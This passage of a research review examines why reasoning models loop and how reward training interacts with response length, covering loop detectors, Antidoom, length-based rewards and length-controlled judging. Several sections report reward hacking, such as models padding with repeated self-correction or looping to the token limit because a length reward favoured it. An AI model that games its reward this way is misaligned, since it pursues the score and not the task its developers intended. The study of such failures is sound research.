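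Pipis and colleagues argue that students loop because they learn their teachers' behaviour imperfectly. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate the problem 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn. If the student can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% across all five and gives each 14%. Restating, at 30%, is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding selects it every time. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student confuses n possible steps, the student gets stuck when

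p > (1 − p)/n

They tested this by training small models to find a path through a graph with five branches. With greedy decoding the models kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, against 20% for guessing a branch at random. When the group added some exploration of wrong branches to the training examples, accuracy at temperature 1 rose to about 72%, but the paths averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature had broken the loops without correcting what the model had learned. (These figures come from a corrected version, for which the group retrained the models after finding an error in how they handled padding.)

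This account fits a real case in which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a probability problem. Pipis and colleagues had both the model and its teacher continue from the point where the model's final loop began. They sampled 50 continuations from each at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. In a different response that had already been repetitive for some time, the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck too. A stronger model can therefore avoid a loop that is about to start but still fail to escape from a context full of repetition.

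Two Phi-4 models are an exception, because they looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Uncertainty about the mathematics can't explain those loops, but the models may have been bad at recognising when to stop.

### Reasoning that goes in circles before the words repeat

Models loop far more on some tasks than on AIME. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems divided equally among seven tasks. Three involve long calculations, such as working out a square root digit by digit. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, logical paradoxes and puzzles about who is telling the truth. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

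Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The table shows the share of LoopBench responses with each kind of loop under the group's standard sampling settings.

| Model | Kind | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pretrained only | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
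| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |

Numerical loops are about as common in the pretrained model as in the reasoning models, which is good evidence that they predate reasoning training. Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models, so something in later training must encourage them. It need not be a reward, since the R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitation. The best commercial models that Duan and colleagues tested, which date from 2025, looped less often. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Opus 4.1 still looped in 4.7% of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.3%.

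Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating statement loops from numerical loops resolves part of the disagreement. Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both the Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, but numerical loops follow no consistent trend and can hide that decline in the total. The effect of distillation is harder to settle, because a newer distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had statement loops in only 6.3% of its responses, a smaller share than the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

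Duan and colleagues studied what happens before a statement loop by grouping the sentences in a looping response into 200 clusters according to the model's internal activations. Sentences with similar meanings usually fell into the same cluster. The response began to cycle through the same few clusters while its wording was still changing, and exact repetition came later. Just before the exact repetition began, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent, often at the start of another attempt at the same step.

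The model's attention then helped keep the loop going, because it concentrated on the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens were all copies of one passage, most of what the model attended to made another copy more likely.

An n-gram count would miss the early stage of such a loop, but a detector that monitored the model's internal activations caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the words began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Duan and colleagues tested it on roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses. If only 2% of responses looped, then even at the lowest of these false-alarm rates, the detector would be right about only 6% of the responses it flagged.

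### Changing the tokens where a loop begins

If a loop depends on a few token choices at its start, changing them should often prevent it. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of Wikipedia passages with an unpruned Llama model and located the start of each loop. They replaced the first two tokens of the loop with alternatives from the model's two most probable choices, then let the model continue. Their CREP measure is the share of outputs dominated by one repeated phrase. It fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with ordinary sampling.

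The greedy result is the clearer test because, with sampling, some loops would have disappeared by chance if the model had tried again from the same point. Greedy decoding would have reproduced the same text without the two replacement tokens, so they must account for the difference. They prevented about 59% of the loops. In the remaining cases, the model still ended up in a loop through different text.

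Lee and colleagues treat looping as the product of two risks, that of entering a loop and that of staying in it. If a model enters a loop with probability R and stays in it at each step with probability ρ, the chance of a loop at least k steps long is roughly

R × ρ^k

Because ρ is raised to the power k, small changes in ρ have a large effect on ρ^k. For a loop of 60 tokens, ρ^k is 0.55 when ρ is 0.99 and only 0.05 when ρ is 0.95.

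A model can also become more prone to looping without being trained against a reward. After Lee and colleagues pruned the same Llama model and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, its CREP under greedy decoding rose from 26.6% to more than 63%. They attribute the rise partly to the loss of plausible alternatives at the points where a loop can start.

Liquid AI, which builds small language models, turned the same idea into a training method called Antidoom, described in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026). The company generates responses to prompts that tend to cause loops and finds the first token of the first repeat in each response. It then trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. In one of the company's early checkpoints, the token that most often began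 a loop was "the", followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But".

Antidoom cut the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding, and cut the rate of the company's own checkpoint from 10.2% to 1.4%. Scores on mathematics and coding tests rose, although the models learned nothing new about either subject from the training data. The company's checkpoint had scored better at higher temperatures before Antidoom but did best with nearly greedy decoding afterwards, so much of the apparent benefit of randomness had come from avoiding loops.

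Liquid AI also found that training with this method for too long often created new loops. Suppressing one set of tokens that start loops could expose others, which took another round to remove.

These results show that developers can remove most loops without changing the reward, but they don't show what caused the loops. Training a model to avoid the first token of a loop would probably work just as well if the model had learned the loop from the reward. Deciding between the two explanations requires comparing loop rates before and after reward training.

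### What reward training adds

Few studies compare how often a model loops before and after reward training, and in most of them something else changed at the same time. The cleanest comparison is between Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained on another model's reasoning, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues found that 43% of the first model's responses looped at temperature zero, compared with 45% of the second's. On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues measured 41.2% and 41.9%. Reward training left the loop rate almost unchanged, as expected if the model inherited its tendency to loop from earlier training, though longer reward training might have changed it more.

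In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its reasoning mode switched off. An AI judge scored each response against a checklist that rewarded visible self-correction, and the model learned to produce too much of it. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of its responses kept rewriting and rechecking earlier steps, often without finishing, which Xie and colleagues call reward hacking. The rate was 26.5% when they scored individual steps instead of whole responses. The form of the reward therefore matters, but comparing two rewards can't show whether either one made loops more common than before training. These figures are also not comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues, because Xie and colleagues counted any response that kept revisiting its steps without converging.

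Reward training can also remove loops when developers design it to. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) reports that one model's loop rate was 15.0% after supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, 4.3% after DPO and 0.4% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For DPO, the company used a looping response as the rejected example whenever one occurred, and it added an n-gram penalty early in reinforcement learning. Because both stages targeted repetition, the figures don't show how a reward that ignored it would have affected looping.

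The strongest evidence against a purely inherited weakness comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose four rounds of DPO raised the share of internally repetitive outputs from 0.3% to 55.5%. But a small initial tendency may have mattered, because the closed-form optimum can only multiply the starting model's probabilities. The increase multiplies the odds of a repetitive output by about 410. If β were 0.1 and training reached the optimum, a constant reward advantage of 0.6 points would be enough to produce it. If the starting rate had been 0.0003%, the same advantage would have raised it to only about 0.1%. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same run, with the starting model already looping occasionally and the reward making loops common.

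Reward training may also increase looping indirectly, by making responses longer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of entering a permanent loop in every 1,000 tokens. It would then loop in about 5% of responses that would otherwise run to 5,000 tokens, and in about 18% of those that would otherwise run to 20,000. A model that learns to reason for longer could therefore loop more often even if the reward didn't favor loops and its chance of looping at any given point stayed the same.

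### How the token limit turns loops into length

A model that loops usually doesn't stop by itself. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, more than 96% of the degenerate outputs ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens. If a share q of responses loop until they reach a limit of L tokens, and the rest have a mean length of m, then

mean length = (1 − q) × m + q × L

Raising the limit by 1,000 tokens therefore adds 1,000 × q tokens to the mean, even if the policy hasn't changed.

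A higher token limit also increases the effect of the loop rate on mean response length. Suppose the responses that don't loop average 2,000 tokens. If the loop rate rises from 2% to 5%, the mean grows by 180 tokens under a limit of 8,000 and by 900 under a limit of 32,000. At the rates that Pipis and colleagues measured with greedy decoding, loops can account for most of the tokens a model writes. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, and if all of those ran to the 30,000-token limit, they would contribute 9,000 tokens to the mean.

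A response that hits a low length limit may be looping, or it may need more tokens to finish. If a developer raises the limit partway through training, they can tell which by running the last checkpoint before the change under both limits. Responses that finish under the higher limit had been cut short, while those that keep repeating the same passage up to the new limit were already looping.

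## The case that longer answers are often better answers

Responses can grow longer because they contain more useful work, not only because they loop until the token limit. A good explanation of a tenancy agreement covers the exceptions as well as the rule, and a proof by cases has to cover every case. A model can also use the extra length to reason. It does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing 5,000 tokens before answering involves far more computation than writing 50. If the starting model's answers are too brief, training that improves them will also lengthen them, and a length penalty will work against that improvement.

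In the formula for the rise in mean length, ασ²/β, the bonus per token (α) could equally be the real value an extra token adds. A rising length curve therefore can't show whether answers are getting better or the reward favors length regardless of quality.

### Detail in chat answers

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of an answer into two parts in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. Information mass rises with length in GPT-4's ordinary answers. On this account, longer answers win comparisons because they contain more information.

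They tested the idea with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers repeated three times won fewer than half of their comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. A judge that favored length alone would have preferred both. However, a triple copy is easy to spot, and entropy also rises when a writer adds false or useless details. In one of their own examples, GPT-4 chose a long, redundant answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose the shorter one.

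Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers GPT-4 gave under different instructions with its ordinary answers, and then with reference answers in the same 200-word length range.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate, ordinary references | Win rate, length-matched references |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

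GPT-4 wrote both answers in every comparison, so a difference in ability between models can't explain these results. People clearly preferred detailed answers to brief ones. When the references were of similar length, the detailed answers' win rate was only about half as far above 50%. That drop could reflect the value of the extra information or a bias toward length, since matching the lengths removes both.

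The group applied the same test to DPO, which had lengthened the answers of three Tülu 2 models by 39% to 45%. Against length-matched references, the models kept 68% to 84% of their gain in win rate, as judged by GPT-4, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

More recent human data support the idea that many readers want the extra material. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings than any other feature. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter or more concise one. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect what people knowingly want, though most participants asked for neither.

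People also want different lengths for different tasks. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on AI models that search the web, using a Bradley-Terry model with a term for response length. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 for factual lookups. Answers to factual lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis. A fixed preference for long text would not vary with the task. But voters still tended to prefer the longer answer for factual lookups, where extra words are hardest to justify.

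Longer answers may also win because of other features they tend to have. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on a French comparison site, found that the effects of length and formatting overlapped heavily. The two most stable correlates of winning were bold text and varied vocabulary. Bold text adds no content, though varied vocabulary could be a sign of richer content.

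Readers do not always prefer the answers that serve them best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a model's answers were correct. They recognised correct answers most often at medium length, 81% of the time, and less often when the answers were short or long. In the medical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer*, preference was negatively associated with safety for both short and long case descriptions, so the association was not confined to the more complicated cases.

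### Accuracy in longer factual answers

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the information in longer answers is true. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each biography into single facts and checked these automatically against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, against Google results. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

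They tested three possible causes. Early mistakes did not spread, since the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before when they put errors into the first sentence. The amount of preceding text also made no difference, since a 200-word section on a person's career was equally accurate after a short section and a long one. Staying on one topic did reduce accuracy. Biographies that spent 400 words on one topic were 2 to 3 points less accurate than those that spent 200 words on each of two. The researchers conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then less reliable ones.

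This is evidence against longer answers, but it doesn't show that the longer answer is worse. If facts are equally dense at every length, the 500-word biography has nearly five times as many true facts as the 100-word one and nearly nine times as many false ones. About 89.5% of the facts in the additional 400 words are true, so the longer version is worth having unless one false fact does more harm than eight or nine true ones do good. A casual reader may well be better off with the longer version, but a patient or a lawyer could reasonably prefer the shorter one.

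### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and longer reasoning

The best-known case for longer answers comes from mathematics. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model using GRPO. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response used the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and average response length also rose steadily.

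The researchers concluded that the model had learned by itself to solve problems by thinking for longer, and that the extra time let it develop habits such as checking its work and trying other approaches. They counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. A longer text contains more of most words, so the total is weak evidence on its own. The timing of "wait" is more informative. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

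Accuracy also rose most on the hardest problems, where extra work should matter most. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, it rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both response length and accuracy jumped. Longer loops could explain the increase in length but not in accuracy, so some responses that had hit the old limit were probably making progress.

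DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed, used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 competition problems with an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, which did not write long chains of reasoning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers barely helped, even though 16 answers would come to about 11,400 tokens. The researchers attribute this to the fact that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a model can correct earlier mistakes within a single long answer. The two models also differ in training, so this comparison can't isolate the value of a long chain.

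These results don't show that all the growth was useful, and the Dr. GRPO work attributes part of such growth to GRPO's division by response length. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model whose responses began at about 500 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.1% to 37.1% as its responses lengthened. But when the group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.3% while responses became slightly shorter. Responses may therefore lengthen because a model starts out too brief. The group considers length a consequence of improvement, not its cause.

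### Two experiments that rewarded length

If length caused better reasoning, rewarding length should improve reasoning. Prasann Singhal and others had already tried a length-only reward in chat, and in 2025 two groups tested rewards for length in mathematics and got opposite results.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models without an answer key. A response earned one point if it put a valid mathematical expression in the box for the final answer, whether or not it was correct. It also earned a length score. With x for the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, the score was

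1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5, and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² above that

This rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. If the format was wrong, the total reward could not exceed zero. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for four of the six models.

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Format and length | Correct-answer reward |
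|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra mathematical training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% |

The reward worked nearly as well as checking the answers, and sometimes better, but most of the gain came from the format. The length score added between 0.1 and 5.3 points across the six models, and a single AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points. The models also had the ability to solve the problems before training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, had already found a correct answer to 94% of the MATH500 problems within 64 attempts. Training mainly made it more likely to find one on the first try.

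Xin and colleagues also tracked the longest-repeated-substring ratio. It started high, largely because the model repeated the command that draws the answer box, then dropped within about 15 steps and stayed low. The same drop occurred with the correct-answer reward, so the length score did not cause it. But the ratio stayed low even when responses later grew by 14%, which does count in the length score's favour. Some responses still exploited the reward. In one, the model failed to solve a puzzle about dog walkers and kept writing that it would solve it "step by step" again.

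Chen and colleagues used a simpler formula, which gave x + 1 for a correct answer and x − 1 for a wrong one. Responses lengthened quickly, but fewer of them finished before the token limit, and accuracy fell. The group calls this reward hacking.

The two formulas give very different scores to the same responses, if a response with no final answer counts as wrong.

| Response | Chen and colleagues' reward | Xin and colleagues' reward |
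|---|---|---|
| Correct, 30% of the maximum length | 1.3 | 1.84 |
| Wrong, 30% of the maximum length | −0.7 | 1.84 |
| Correct, 90% of the maximum length | 1.9 | 0.72 |
| Loop that runs to the limit | 0 | −1 |

Under the first formula, a loop that runs to the limit scores higher than any wrong answer that finishes, so looping is the best strategy on a problem the policy can't solve. GRPO makes this worse. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. Under the second formula, a loop gets the lowest possible score, even though that reward ignores correctness.

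Differences between the models or the training setups might also have mattered, but when Xin and colleagues tried the simpler formula in their own setup, 52.9% of responses were running into the limit by step 54, and accuracy had dropped sharply. Moving the peak of their own length score from 50% of the maximum to 40%, 60% or 80% gave similar accuracy. With the peak at 100%, responses soon ran into the limit, even though a response still needed a valid final answer to earn a positive reward. Requiring a valid answer was therefore not enough by itself, and the reward also had to stop rising well before the limit.

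A cap can work even when the reward counts something very crude. Chen and colleagues rewarded words such as "however", "wait" and "verify", up to 20 of them. Responses grew longer without the loss of accuracy that came with their other methods. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) instead penalises a wrong answer for being shorter than a target length, which is the starting model's length on that problem plus a fixed increment. Correct answers, and wrong ones that reach the target, gain nothing from further length.

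### Length and difficulty

Across a set of questions, wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found this in mathematics. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports the same pattern for ten leading models on chemistry problems and suggests that long responses may reflect unproductive reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe and found that errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex benchmark.

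These comparisons can be misleading because models write longer answers and make more mistakes on hard questions. The table shows invented results for two questions, each with 50 short attempts and 50 long ones.

| Question | Short attempts | Correct | Long attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 80% | 3,000 tokens | 90% |
| Hard | 8,000 tokens | 20% | 12,000 tokens | 40% |

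Longer attempts do better on both questions. Yet over all 200 attempts, the wrong answers average 8,294 tokens and the correct ones 4,304, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard question. Someone relying on those averages might train the model to write less and lose accuracy on both questions. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, length and accuracy rose together while the AIME questions stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the pattern. But everything else about the policy was changing too, so the added length may not be what raised accuracy.

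A fairer test compares several attempts at the same question, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *To Think or Not to Think* with Qwen3 models on two sets of mathematics problems. They measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that the model solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. On the other questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses, or slightly below it, and fell in either direction. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise describes accuracy as often rising and then falling with length.

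The group's measure of length makes such a peak more likely. Correct responses cluster around their own average length by definition, so accuracy will peak there whenever wrong responses are more spread out. The result still shows that wrong responses include both unusually short and unusually long ones. It doesn't show that changing their length would have made them correct, because a model that has already made a mistake may keep writing in an attempt to correct it.

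Training experiments give stronger evidence about cause and effect. When He, Zhou and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for brevity as well as correctness, its responses became shorter and more accurate on many questions that it had solved 25% to 50% of the time. When they instead gave a reward proportional to the number of tokens, responses lengthened, but the later growth tended to come with more repetitive cycles of reasoning.

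They then let the question determine whether to reward shorter or longer responses. For each group of sampled responses, their method compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves and rewards length in the direction of the more accurate half. If the halves tie, it applies no length reward. The method improved accuracy by up to 4 points over ordinary GRPO on problems from HMMT 2026, a high-school mathematics competition, and the 4-billion-parameter model used up to 37% fewer tokens than before training. Chen and colleagues had earlier tried training only on questions where correct responses were longer than wrong ones. Responses grew longer, but accuracy suffered, perhaps because that method could not favour shorter answers once extra length stopped helping.

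## How much of the reward gain is length alone

When no program can check an answer, one way to tell padding from improvement is to compare responses of equal length from before and after training. If the reward gain disappears, it came from longer responses. If the gain remains, the policy also improved at something else that raises the reward model's score.

### Non-length reward gain

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much reward rises among responses of similar length. They sorted responses from the starting model and the trained policy into bins 20 tokens wide and found each model's average reward in every bin. They then averaged the trained policy's gains over the starting model across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more responses. This average is the non-length reward gain, and dividing it by the total gain gives the share that a change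 in length can't account for.

An invented example with two bins shows how it works.

| Bin | Reward before | Reward after | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| Long | 1.0 | 1.1 | 20% | 80% |

Average reward rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Within each length bin it rises by only 0.1, so about 14% of the gain is not due to length. The other 0.6 comes from moving 60% of the answers into a bin that scores one point higher.

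The two parts always add up to the total if both models contribute the same number of responses. With p for a bin's share of the responses and r for its average reward,

total gain = sum of (average p × change in r) + sum of (average r × change in p)

The first sum is the non-length gain, and the second is the gain from the shift in length. The choice of weights matters when some bins improve more than others. Suppose only the long answers in the example had improved, from 1.0 to 1.2. The non-length share would then be 13% with the combined weights, 5% with the starting model's weights, and 21% with the trained policy's.

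The method needs bins that contain responses from both models, so it fails when training lengthens nearly every answer. The two models' responses in a bin may also answer different prompts. Before training, a 200-token answer is probably a response to a question that needs that length, but after training it could be a response to almost any question.

Singhal and colleagues used one question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long paragraph about the other options. The correction would count toward the non-length gain if the reward model scored correct long answers above wrong long ones. Any value in the added explanation would count toward the length gain, because long answers already had explanations before training. The length gain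 therefore includes useful detail as well as padding.

### Results on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes determining which answer counts as better. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both responses and was told to make one of them unhelpful.

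| Dataset | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from longer answers. The paper's introduction says the improvement disappears at similar lengths in two of the three settings, but about a quarter of it remained on RLCD and a larger share on Stack. That doesn't necessarily mean Stack's reward model was less biased toward length. The experiments limited responses to 256 tokens, so the mean of 257 on Stack implies that nearly every answer ran to the limit. The starting model's answers were already close to that limit, so training could gain little reward by making them longer.

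For WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before and after training fell into the same length bins. The group therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the policies closer to the starting model. The non-length share of the gain was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The WebGPT share rose because the total gain had shrunk to 0.20, while the non-length gain had barely changed, from 0.02 to 0.03.

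The reward models gave much higher scores to longer answers. When the group sampled eight answers to each prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Differences between prompts can't explain these correlations, because they were calculated separately for each prompt.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward model trained on WebGPT depended most on length, even though length predicted preferences less well there than on the other datasets. This is perhaps because the model learned little else, as its accuracy was 61.5%, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

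Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions for individual pairs of answers over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the two scores stayed close together. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in most of the pairs where the wrong answer scored much higher. A small number of easy, length-biased examples may therefore have had a large influence on the reward.

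DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. A reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness gave scores that correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the responses. PPO therefore does not lengthen answers under every reward, which supports the view that the learned preferences drove the growth in these runs.

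### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what the answer contains:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens earns a reward of 0.64, one of 156 earns 1 and one of 312 earns 0. The targets were 250 tokens for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model, with its mean length in tokens in brackets. The last row shows the result of choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model, without any reward training.

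| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. By this test, training against the learned reward models improved the policies no more than rewarding word count alone could have.

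The other two rows weaken the case that the judges simply preferred longer text. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length reward won 56% of its comparisons, though its answers were only 18 tokens longer than the starting model's. The longest-of-eight answers were longer still and won 48%. On RLCD, dropping the KL penalty made the answers much longer and removed nearly all of the advantage. Training with both the length reward and the KL penalty must have improved something other than length.

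Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target with more descriptive text. This is plausible, but a loop can add little to the KL penalty once it has started, because the reference model also gives the next copy a high probability. The group also sampled with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the policies would have looped without it.

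Another weakness is that the judges, 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models, may themselves favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. By contrast, the policy that Shen and colleagues trained on a mostly length-based reward model scored below its starting model. The results may disagree because the studies used different judges, or because Singhal and colleagues' formula stops rewarding length beyond a target.

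### Attempts to remove the dependence on length

If length is only a shortcut, stopping the policy from gaining reward through length should make it improve in other ways. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO and three to the reward model's training data. The table shows the mean length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO, where above 50% means the change helped. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

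| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Larger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescale rewards using recent averages | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Leave long answers out of the update | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Subtract a length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Balance the comparisons by length | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
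| Add mismatched answers as bad examples | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Keep only low-confidence comparisons | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the mean length from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers to those from ordinary PPO 49% of the time. The hundred or so extra tokens from ordinary PPO therefore raised the reward without noticeably improving the answers in the judges' view. On RLCD, most of the changes lowered the win rate. No change worked well on all three datasets.

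The balanced Stack data gave the best evidence that a reward model can teach something besides length. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. The policy trained against the resulting reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and these won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. This result is hard to attribute to judges who favour long text.

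Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, it removed the positive correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the balanced training data did not favor longer answers. The group suggests that the reward model may still have relied on a few easy examples. It may also have learned to give higher scores to a useful quality, such as specific advice, that tends to make an answer longer.

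These results all come from 7-billion-parameter policies with a short token limit. Moving to a 13-billion-parameter reward model improved accuracy only slightly, but 13 billion parameters is still small by current standards. The 2% figure for WebGPT comes from a weak reward model trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and applying it to reward training in general would be a mistake.

### Correcting an automatic judge for length

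When a policy's reward rises because its answers get longer, judges who favour long answers can also rate the policy as better. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, had this problem. It uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 prefers the model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

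They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it is

P(m preferred) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

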